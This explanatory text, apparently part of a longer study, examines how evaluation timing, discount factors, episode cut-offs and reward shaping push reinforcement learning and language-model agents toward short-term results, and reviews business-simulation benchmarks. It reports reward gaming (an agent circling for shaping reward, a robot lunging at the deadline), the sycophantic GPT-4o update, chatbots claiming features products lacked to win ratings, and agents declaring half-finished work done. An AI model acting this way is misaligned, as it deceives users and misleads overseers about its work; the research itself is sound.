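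Suppose an agent feels each loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. The sound strategy from the start of this section gains 0.1*s* per period on average, but the extra pain of losses comes to about 0.35*s*, so an agent who evaluates it every period will reject it. Over 16 periods, the average gain is 1.6*s* and the extra pain is only about 0.9*s*, so an agent who evaluates it every 16 periods will accept it. The agent switches from rejecting the strategy to accepting it when the interval between evaluations reaches about eight periods. The strategy and the agent's preferences stay the same, so the difference comes only from how the results are grouped.

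Gneezy and Potters (1997) tested this in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*. Each round, students could bet part of a sum of money on a lottery, with a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Those who saw the results and chose a stake every round bet about half their money, while those who did so only every three rounds bet about two thirds. Since the second group also had to commit to a stake for three rounds, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing results. Later laboratory studies generally found that people with infrequent feedback invested 30 to 80 percent more.

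The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *Myopic Loss Aversion* reports the effect among professional traders in a field experiment, so it isn't confined to students with small stakes. But *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2017) found that when the experiment was more like ordinary investing, people who saw their returns less often did not put more money into shares. The effect also depended on the pattern of returns and on whether there was a delay of several days between choosing an investment and learning the result. This sensitivity to delay makes it risky to generalise from the laboratory to slow projects, where an agent may wait months to learn whether a choice was good.

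## Discounting and cut-off points in reinforcement learning

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent influences how much the agent values later rewards by choosing the discount factor γ and the point at which each training episode stops. Designers often make both choices to keep training fast and stable, so the agent may favour quick projects for reasons unrelated to the task.

### How far ahead an agent looks

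In symbols, the discounted return is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the agent's next action, *r*₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after *k* more steps. It should wait only if γ to the power *k* is above 0.1. With γ at 0.9, that means waiting up to 21 steps. With γ at 0.99, it means up to 229.

Engineers often summarise the discount factor γ by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe this as a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still have much influence. It isn't a hard limit, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its weight, and a large enough reward well beyond the horizon can still influence the agent's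 choices.

In the four-quarter example, an agent that takes one step per quarter chooses the slow project only if γ is above about 0.74, the same threshold as for an equal risk of dismissal at every review.

The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962 that, above a critical value of γ, an agent that maximises the discounted return also maximises the undiscounted total. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example of what can happen below that value. An agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and each step carries a penalty of 1, except in a puddle on the way, where the penalty is 0.5. The best route has a total penalty of 6.5. An agent with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle until time runs out, for a total penalty of 11. If γ is 0.5, staying in the puddle forever has a discounted penalty of 1, the same as a single step outside it.

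Raising γ doesn't always improve the agent's choice. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), one path gives a reward of 10 at once, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The first path has the higher total reward, and the agent chooses it when γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72. Between those values, the agent chooses the second path because the discounted gain exceeds the discounted loss by more than 10. A slightly longer horizon can therefore be worse than a very short one if it includes a project's benefits but not its later losses.

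### The length of a step

Since γ applies once per step, a horizon of 100 steps could be 100 days or 100 minutes.

| Length of a step | Effective horizon with γ at 0.99 | γ needed for a horizon of about 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 100 weeks | 0.932 |
| A day | 100 days | 0.99 |
| An hour | about 4 days | 0.99958 |
| A minute | under 2 hours | 0.999993 |

A designer who shortens the step must raise the discount factor γ to keep the horizon fixed in days. The new γ is the old γ raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old step length. For example, a γ of 0.99 for daily steps becomes 0.99 to the power 1/24, or about 0.99958, for hourly steps. Tallec and colleagues point out that if γ stays the same, the agent becomes more short-sighted as the steps get shorter.

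Suppose a designer makes each step one review interval long, so the agent acts and receives a score at each review. Moving from daily to hourly reviews while keeping γ at 0.99 would cut the longest worthwhile wait for a tenfold reward from 229 days to less than 10. More frequent review does cause short-termism in this case, but the problem is unusually easy to fix because it arises from tying the discount to the step instead of the calendar.

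Very short steps cause another problem that converting γ doesn't solve. Many agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of taking each action for one step and acting well from then on. Suppose a poor action earns 24 less reward than a good one over a day. Over an hour it earns only 1 less, while the value of everything that follows is about as large as before. An error of 5 in the estimates could now make the poor action look better than the good one.

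Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference in value between actions vanishes as the step length approaches zero. In their experiments, two standard methods based on Q-learning collapsed when the steps were small, even with γ adjusted. Their own method performed much better because it estimates the advantage of each action per unit of time. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a further mismatch between the discrete-time and continuous-time definitions of return. A designer who wants an agent to act every minute therefore has to do more than raise γ.

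### Why engineers accept short horizons

A task with a long horizon calls for a γ close to 1, but this makes the return noisier because distant rewards count for more. Suppose luck adds an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to every reward. The discounted return then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 when γ is 0.9 and about 7.1 when γ is 0.99, so the agent needs roughly ten times as much experience to measure the second return as precisely as the first.

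Tessler and Mannor trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with values of γ from 0.9 to 1 and scored every version on its total undiscounted reward. Performance was best at about 0.99, although in theory higher values should have done at least as well. At lower values the robot did not plan far enough ahead, and at higher values training became unstable.

A high γ also increases the risk of overfitting, which means learning patterns that exist in the training data only by chance. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that estimates from data how its actions change the world and then plans as if the estimates were right. They distinguish the γ that the task specifies from the γ that the agent uses for planning. When the planning γ is 0, errors about the future can't mislead the agent. As it rises, more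 plans could be best, depending on what the agent believes about the future. With 10 situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible plans, and at least 256 of them can be best for some set of beliefs once the planning γ is high enough. An agent with little data may then choose a plan because of a chance pattern in that data.

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from planning with a lower γ than the task specifies. It is the sum of two terms. The first, the bias, comes from ignoring later rewards and is

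(γₜ − γ) / ((1 − γₜ)(1 − γ)),

multiplied by the largest possible reward, where γₜ is the task's discount factor. The second comes from errors in the estimates. It is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as the data grow. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² a hundred times smaller, but it raises the bias term from 0 to 90 times the largest reward. The most an agent could earn in such a task is 100 times the largest reward, so the limit allows for a nearly total loss. It explains the trade-off well but is too loose to help a designer pick a value.

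Jiang and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in experiments on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 10 situations, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of data. The best planning γ was on average between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. These tasks probably make short horizons look better than they would on a slow project, where the effects of a choice last longer. Each action led at random to one of five situations, so the effects of any one choice faded quickly.

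Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in a common family of learning methods is equivalent to keeping the higher γ and adding a penalty on large estimates of future reward, after some rescaling of the rewards and the learning rate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 amounts to a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each estimate. In their tests, lowering γ helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the possible situations, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the task to another.

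Amit and colleagues also tried a standard alternative, penalising large parameters in the model while leaving γ at its true value. It worked about as well in small grid tasks. So a designer who shortens the horizon to suppress noise might get the same benefit without making the agent less patient, although the two methods differed in some larger tasks.

The argument for a short horizon also weakens as an agent learns. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) show in *POMRL* that an agent facing a series of related tasks can pool what it learns and plan further ahead as its estimates improve. They note that researchers typically score agents on Atari video games by the undiscounted total but train them with a lower γ. A value that made sense early in a project can easily stay in the code after there is enough data to justify a higher one. Jiang and colleagues found that no fixed γ was best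 for every amount of data, and that choosing it again by testing plans on data held back from training came close to the best result each time.

### Episodes that stop before the work does

Designers usually train an agent in episodes of limited length and then reset the task, so that the agent experiences many different situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right way to handle the limit depends on whether it is part of the task. For example, the 90-minute limit is part of a football match, but a walking robot should keep walking after its training episode stops.

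After each step, an agent typically moves its estimate of a situation's value towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next situation. Researchers call this bootstrapping. When a task has truly ended, the second term is zero because nothing follows. A common mistake is to set that term to zero when the episode has only run out of time.

Suppose training in the four-quarter example stops after the third quarter. If the program treats this as a true ending, the agent will favour the quick project, just as it did when the scoring window closed early. The program should instead use the agent's estimate of what an almost finished slow project is worth, which should be close to 20. But if every episode starts in the first quarter and stops after the third, the agent never receives the 20 and so cannot learn that estimate. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend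 starting episodes from varied points in the task.

An experiment on a small grid shows how the handling of time limits changes what an agent learns. The grid had a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and each episode started from a random cell and lasted three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending learned to head for whichever goal was nearer. An agent that also counted the rewards it could expect after the cut-off learned to head for the goal worth 50. Episode length and rewards were the same for both agents.

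The correction also worked on the Hopper robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the corrected agent could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard agent. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to review slow work early, because they show that short episodes need not produce a short-sighted agent if the last score includes a good estimate of what comes next.

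When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time is left. Without that information, the agent can't tell whether a situation will lead to further rewards or a sudden stop, so it learns a misleading average of the two. Agents that knew the remaining time did better on several standard control tasks, partly by exploiting the deadline. In the Hopper task, the agent learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, which gained some distance but made the robot fall over. This is the best strategy if only the distance at the deadline counts, but a bad one if the robot is needed afterwards.

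### Interim rewards that cancel out

An agent that receives its only reward at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it by trial and error, so designers often add interim rewards for progress, which they call reward shaping. These rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

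Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid such loops. The designer assigns every situation a number called its potential, Φ, which represents how promising the situation is. For a step from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over two steps, with the second discounted by γ, the extra rewards add up to

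(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − Φ₀.

The middle potential, Φ₁, cancels, as does every other potential between the first and the last, however many steps there are. If the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards always add up to −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. They change the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. The bicycle would gain nothing by riding in a circle, since it would lose on the way out whatever reward it had gained on the way in.

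The slow project in the four-quarter example shows how this works. Suppose there is no discounting, and the designer gives the project a potential of 5 after one quarter, 10 after two and 15 after three. Everything else, including the finished project, has a potential of 0.

| Quarter | Output | Change in potential | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
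| 4 | 20 | −15 | 5 |

The agent now receives 5 each quarter, compared with 3 from the quick project, and its total for the year is still 20. If it abandons the project after two quarters, it loses the 10 it has received. Frequent feedback need not favour the quick project if it rewards progress and removes that reward when the progress is lost.

Ng and colleagues also show that, unless the designer knows more about the task, no other kind of interim reward is sure to leave the best plan unchanged. The potential can be quite crude. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes one of their tests, in which an agent had to cross a grid and 80 percent of its moves went in the intended direction. As the potential, they used minus the estimated number of steps remaining, which they calculated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

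The ideal potential is the reward that the agent can still expect if it acts as well as possible. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that with this potential every best action earns zero and every other action earns less. The agent can therefore recognise a good move at once. A designer who knew this potential would already have solved the task. A poor estimate of it can make the best plan harder to find, but can't change which plan is best.

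### The limits of shaping

Shaping helps an agent find distant rewards, but it doesn't make the agent care about them more. It preserves the agent's preferences, including harmful ones. Suppose γ is 0.5 per quarter. The slow project is then worth 2.5 to the agent and the quick one about 5.6. If the designer computes the extra rewards with the same γ, as the guarantee requires, the agent still prefers the quick project.

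The designer could ignore the formula and give a reward of 5 for each quarter of progress. The slow project would then be worth about 9.4 to the agent, which is enough. But, as in the bicycle example, the agent could also exploit the reward by starting a project, collecting 5, and abandoning it in the next quarter, when losing the 5 counts for only 2.5.

Tessler and Mannor pursue the same goal more carefully. Their program compares whole episodes and learns a substitute reward that leads an agent with a short horizon to maximise the undiscounted total. They prove that such a reward exists for any γ above 0, although it may have to depend on the time as well as the situation. In the Hopper task, their method improved performance at γ = 0.99 and at lower values. The proof fails at γ = 0, which some researchers choose as a safety measure.

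Shaping can also go wrong at a cut-off. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. Suppose the episode in the table stops after the third quarter and the designer forgets to set the potential to zero. The agent keeps 15 for a project that has produced nothing, and it would keep the same 15 for one that was certain to fail in the fourth quarter. If the designer remembers, the agent receives 5, 5 and then −10, so the slow project is worth nothing, as it was without shaping. Interim rewards of this kind can't make up for a scoring window that closes before the payoff.

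Discounting creates a different difficulty, because when γ is below 1, a small improvement can earn a negative reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a situation with a potential of 50 must raise it by slightly more than 0.5 to avoid a negative reward. The best plan does not change, but early in training the agent may learn to avoid the small steps in the right direction that make up much of slow work.

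How much shaping helps also depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that giving a learner these extra rewards has the same effect as adding the potentials to those estimates. Poor initial estimates can therefore waste the benefit of shaping. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates were too high, every untried action looked better than the right one, and if they were too low, the agent could settle on the first mediocre action it tried. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by shifting all the potentials by a constant, but the shift can cause problems at the end of an episode, where the potential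 must remain zero.

These complications may be one reason engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler interim rewards that can change which plan is best. An engineer who can watch a robot fall over or run in circles can correct the reward and try again, but this is much harder when the agent's mistakes take months to appear.

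### Learning over several horizons at once

Designers have to choose γ before they know which horizon suits the task, and the best value can vary a lot between tasks. Samiei and colleagues compared ten discount factors on small grid tasks. When an agent had to collect 40 scattered items, horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best, and the longer one was better when the items were further apart. When it had to reach a single large reward without touching lava, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. In a third task, with a jackpot that disappeared after a while and a few small rewards nearby, the best horizon was 128 steps.

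An alternative agent learns with multiple discount factors at once. It keeps a separate set of value estimates for each factor, and a small network weights the sets according to the situation. The network learns these weights by predicting undiscounted rewards, so short-horizon estimates gain weight only where they help to predict the total reward.

The agent faced the three tasks in turn, switching every 4,000 episodes, and its return stayed between 36 and 40 in every run. This was comparable to the return from the best single discount factor for each task. In the third task, the agent always reached the 36-point jackpot but collected the 4 points from the small rewards less reliably. In five of the runs, the network gave most weight to discount factors that performed poorly when used alone.

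This is a promising way to avoid committing to one horizon, but the test was easy. The grids were small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every action in every position. The researchers also reset the learning rate and the amount of random exploration at each switch, so the agent didn't have to detect that the task had changed.

### Outcome rewards and step rewards for language models

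A developer training a language model on long tasks can reward it once for the outcome, for example when a finished program passes its tests, or reward individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents for long tasks. It concludes that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are responding with signals for individual steps. Some train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps. Others work on credit assignment, dividing the credit for a result among the actions that led to it.

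Long tasks are a problem for outcome rewards. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. It will complete a 10-step task in about 90 percent of attempts, a 100-step task in about 37 percent, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Nearly every attempt at the longest task scores zero, whether the agent went wrong at step 3 or step 990, so the developer has almost nothing to train on.

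An outcome reward without a discount suits slow work, because a success is worth the same whether it takes 50 steps or 5,000, so the agent has no reason to hurry. A discount can favour a faster but less reliable method. Suppose a quick fix to a program takes 50 steps and works 60 percent of the time, while a thorough repair takes 200 steps and works 95 percent of the time. With γ at 0.99 per step, the quick fix is worth 0.36 and the thorough repair only 0.13. The effect of γ also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one token (a word or part of a word), a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 tokens, roughly the length of a short paragraph. If a step is a whole action, such as running a set of tests, the same γ might cover a day's work.

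Step rewards let the agent learn from a failed attempt, but they can also bring back the bicycle's problem. An agent that earns a fixed amount for each step that looks useful has a reason to take more of them, even if they don't help finish the task. A safer design would use the estimated chance of success as the potential. If the estimate rises from 20 to 50 percent after one action, the agent earns 0.3. If it then falls to 40 percent, the agent loses 0.1. With no discount and a reliable check of the outcome at the end, mistakes in the estimates cancel, as the potentials do in the slow project. An agent that had overstated its progress would lose the extra reward when the task failed.

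The final check isn't always reliable. Chen and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents repair real software. The research found that a substantial share of reported successes came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data. Outcome rewards based on such tests would teach an agent to satisfy the tests.

Researchers are moving towards step rewards, but it is much less clear how much these rewards help. In most of the categories that Chen and colleagues use, between 58 and 77 percent of the papers appeared in 2026, which leaves little time to repeat the experiments. Chen and colleagues also warn that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a developer rewards detailed plans in both training and evaluation, an agent will appear to improve even if it completes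 no more tasks. A fairer comparison would train one agent on outcomes and another on steps with the same computing power, then count how many long tasks each finishes.

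## Language models rated at once and tested over long tasks

Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give during a conversation or just after it. A person who acts on a chatbot's advice may not learn for weeks whether it was good, so a model can earn a high rating for advice that only sounds good. Programs are easier to judge quickly because they pass or fail their tests within minutes.

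### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

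In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

OpenAI gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

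The standard pre-launch test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. It also plans to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

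OpenAI's later account, which puts more emphasis on what the tests measured, seems a better diagnosis than its first, which suggests a problem of timing. The sycophancy was clear within three days of the launch, and a longer trial that counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might well have approved the update too. Neither account gives figures for long-term satisfaction, so it is hard to say how much the early timing of the ratings contributed.

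### Ratings before and after a purchase

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of when a rating is given. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The customer has one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' features and has to ask about them. The chatbot has a list that leaves some of the features unspecified.

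Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons made by a larger language model. The larger model played the customer, decided what to buy, and then judged which of two chatbots had given better service. The researchers did the same for advice on restaurants and online courses.

The study measured customer satisfaction and true utility. Satisfaction is the customer's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the essential feature. If the purchase has the feature, true utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 has a true utility of 0.77.

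When customers rated the chatbots right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. The chatbots learned to claim features that the products lacked or that the list did not mention. Liang and colleagues then tried a method they call hindsight simulation. After the customer chose, a language model simulated the outcome, for example whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution, and the customer rated the chatbot knowing that outcome.

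| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on predicted verdicts | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted verdicts | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on the comparisons | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on the comparisons | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

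These figures are for shopping advice from Llama 2 7B, one of the small models. Only an unsuitable purchase gives a negative score, so the average of −0.71 in the first row means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be very accurate to help. A customer who rates the advice at once has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess more optimistic. The simulation ignores what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to simulate the outcomes, reinforcement learning still gave a true utility of 0.12.

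They also prove a limit on the error that remains when an evaluator sees only part of the future. If the evaluator sees *N* further steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ)

times the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, where γ is the user's discount factor. With γ at 0.9, this limit is 9 when the evaluator sees none of the future, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short look ahead may therefore be of little use if the user cares about effects that arrive much later.

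The method also worked with people. Liang and colleagues gave 200 participants a shopping task with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and then rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
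|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A reviewer who had only the first row could not have told the two chatbots apart.

The training itself depended on simulated customers, so it matters how closely they resemble real ones. In ten test scenarios with 30 people each, the simulated customer preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95 percent of cases. That is reassuring for shopping, but majority votes hide disagreement between people. Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is also much easier than simulating whether a course will help someone's career. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold in several stages.

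Customers who rate a chatbot after seeing the outcome can still lack relevant information. In most of the experiments, they learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got what they asked for and never learned about the cheaper model, so they had no reason to complain, and delaying the rating did not help.

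### Running a company for 500 days

In these experiments, the consequences fell on the customer, not the chatbot. An agent that runs a business for months, by contrast, faces the consequences of its own earlier decisions, and it may handle them badly for at least three reasons. It may lack the ability to plan and carry out a long task, it may have habits from training that suit short tasks, or it may be reacting to what its instructions say about a coming review. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues describe failures that suggest a lack of ability, such as losing track of an earlier decision or declaring a half-finished job done.

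*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each agent a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers, and tells it to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. Many costs are immediate, while the resulting revenue or reputation may take weeks to appear. The agent can't observe customer satisfaction directly, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

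The researchers ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting cash.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Best of the other 13 models | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

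The rule-based program kept its prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers. The researchers tried many versions of its rules and reported the best one, which gave it an advantage. Even so, its result shows that a company could do well in this simulation without clever planning.

In a second experiment, the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents about the change. No model finished above its starting cash. If the agents' main weakness were neglect of the distant future, a short task should have suited them much better. An agent that cared only about cash on day 50 could also have preserved its cash by spending very little. The result suggests that the agents lacked ability, although 50 days may be too short for even a good strategy to earn back its costs.

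Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three much weaker models, and spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked best. The software around the model also affected performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when the researchers ran them in Claude Code and Codex, two popular programs for coding agents, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day.

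Some behaviour that looks short-sighted was probably a sensible response to the scoring. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol built up a large customer base, then let it shrink to nothing by day 420. The score counted only cash on day 500, so it gave no credit for customers who would have kept paying afterwards, though a real owner would have wanted to keep them. Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and still finished with more cash, so abandoning them wasn't necessary for a high score.

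### Noticing a delayed effect without acting on it

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested newer models on a task that closes this gap in the scoring. An agent buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If the shelves are empty, the business loses sales that never appear in its records. If a restaurant receives less than it ordered, it may order less for weeks. The agent can protect restaurants from shortages by paying about 2.5 times the wholesale price for emergency supplies, but that leaves less cash for future stock.

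The simulation scores the agent once, after the last day, on the change in the value of the business. From this, it subtracts an estimate of the future orders the business has lost because of earlier short deliveries. An agent therefore can't raise its score by letting customers down in the final week.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on wholesalers' usual practices | $10,795 |
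| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest of 16 models | −$8,667 |

The other 12 models also earned less than the fixed rule. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models closely and found that all of them bought too little, between 5 and 42 percent less than the rule. The agents often had the information to do better. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60 percent of the forecast. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

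To check whether the notes were right, the researchers replayed 50 such episodes from two models and placed the orders that the notes had called for but the agents had mostly failed to place. This raised the value of the business by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

The pattern was similar when short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of 323 runs, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall, but it then protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of those runs. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs and acted promptly in none of them. It is fairer to compare the 12 with the 69 than with all 323, because some agents protected most of their customers early and had less to correct. Gemini 4 Argon responded well in one run. It protected two customers on day 2, saw on day 10 that orders from the other four had roughly halved, and protected those four the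 same morning.

Buying too little looks like short-termism because it saves money now and loses sales later. But the simulation scored each agent only once, at the end, so frequent scoring during the task can't explain it. The remaining explanations are a lack of ability or a habit from training.

Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of training a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They first rewarded good restocking decisions for single items. The daily scores went up but profit over the 90 days went down, because decisions on different days share the same cash, delivery fees and ageing stock. They then restarted recorded runs from a day between 60 and 85, let the model continue to the end and rewarded it when it beat the original run's final profit.

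They tested the trained model on a business not used in training. It recognised the effects of empty shelves in 86 percent of cases, about the same as the 85 percent before training. But it withdrew protection from customers an average of once per 90-day run, down from 5.8 times, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 runs, down from three. Training changed the model's actions far more than its ability to recognise problems, as one would expect if poor follow-through is partly a habit.

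The trained model still lost $4,495 per run on average. That was $1,489 better than before training, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could be due to chance. The model kept its promises to customers by spending $11,868 per run on emergency supplies, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Its better habit of keeping promises exposed its poor planning, since it usually held less than a day's stock even though suppliers took more than a day on average to deliver.

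### What an interim review would have shown

*AhaBench* (2026) tests agents that run a vending business for a simulated year. The strongest language models finished the year in profit, while a fixed restocking policy lost $257 on average. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead on average, but it recovered so late that its running profit averaged −$10 over the year. A principal who reviewed the business during the long period of losses might have shut it down.

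Interim measures other than profit can mislead too. In *AutoVend* (2026), another vending test, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan in net assets, more than twice as much as the next model. But no model was best on all five measures, and the more profitable agents were not consistently better at pricing or controlling their stock. A reviewer who judged the agents early on those skills could have picked a less profitable one.

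Some agents do less as time passes. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 46 active listings to eight, and Qwen3.7-Max's activity fell from 64 to 31 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol slowed down in the last two months with one agent program but stayed almost fully active with another. This looks more like difficulty sustaining a long task than a settled preference for early results, because such a preference would not obviously depend on the program.

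Agents can also put work off. *ReLiveGym* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to produce a daily digest. It did so for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver the rest on the final day. Other agents stuck with a poor strategy they chose at the start. Feedback during the task corrected some of these failures, which supports reviewing long work before it ends.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, with regular scores along the way. Notes from earlier attempts usually helped within a task, but they could also keep an agent on an approach that was better than close alternatives but worse than a very different one. The researchers judged only three of the 252 best solutions to be new methods. Regular scoring may encourage small improvements rather than new methods, but the experiment doesn't show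 that it did, because new methods are rare in most research.

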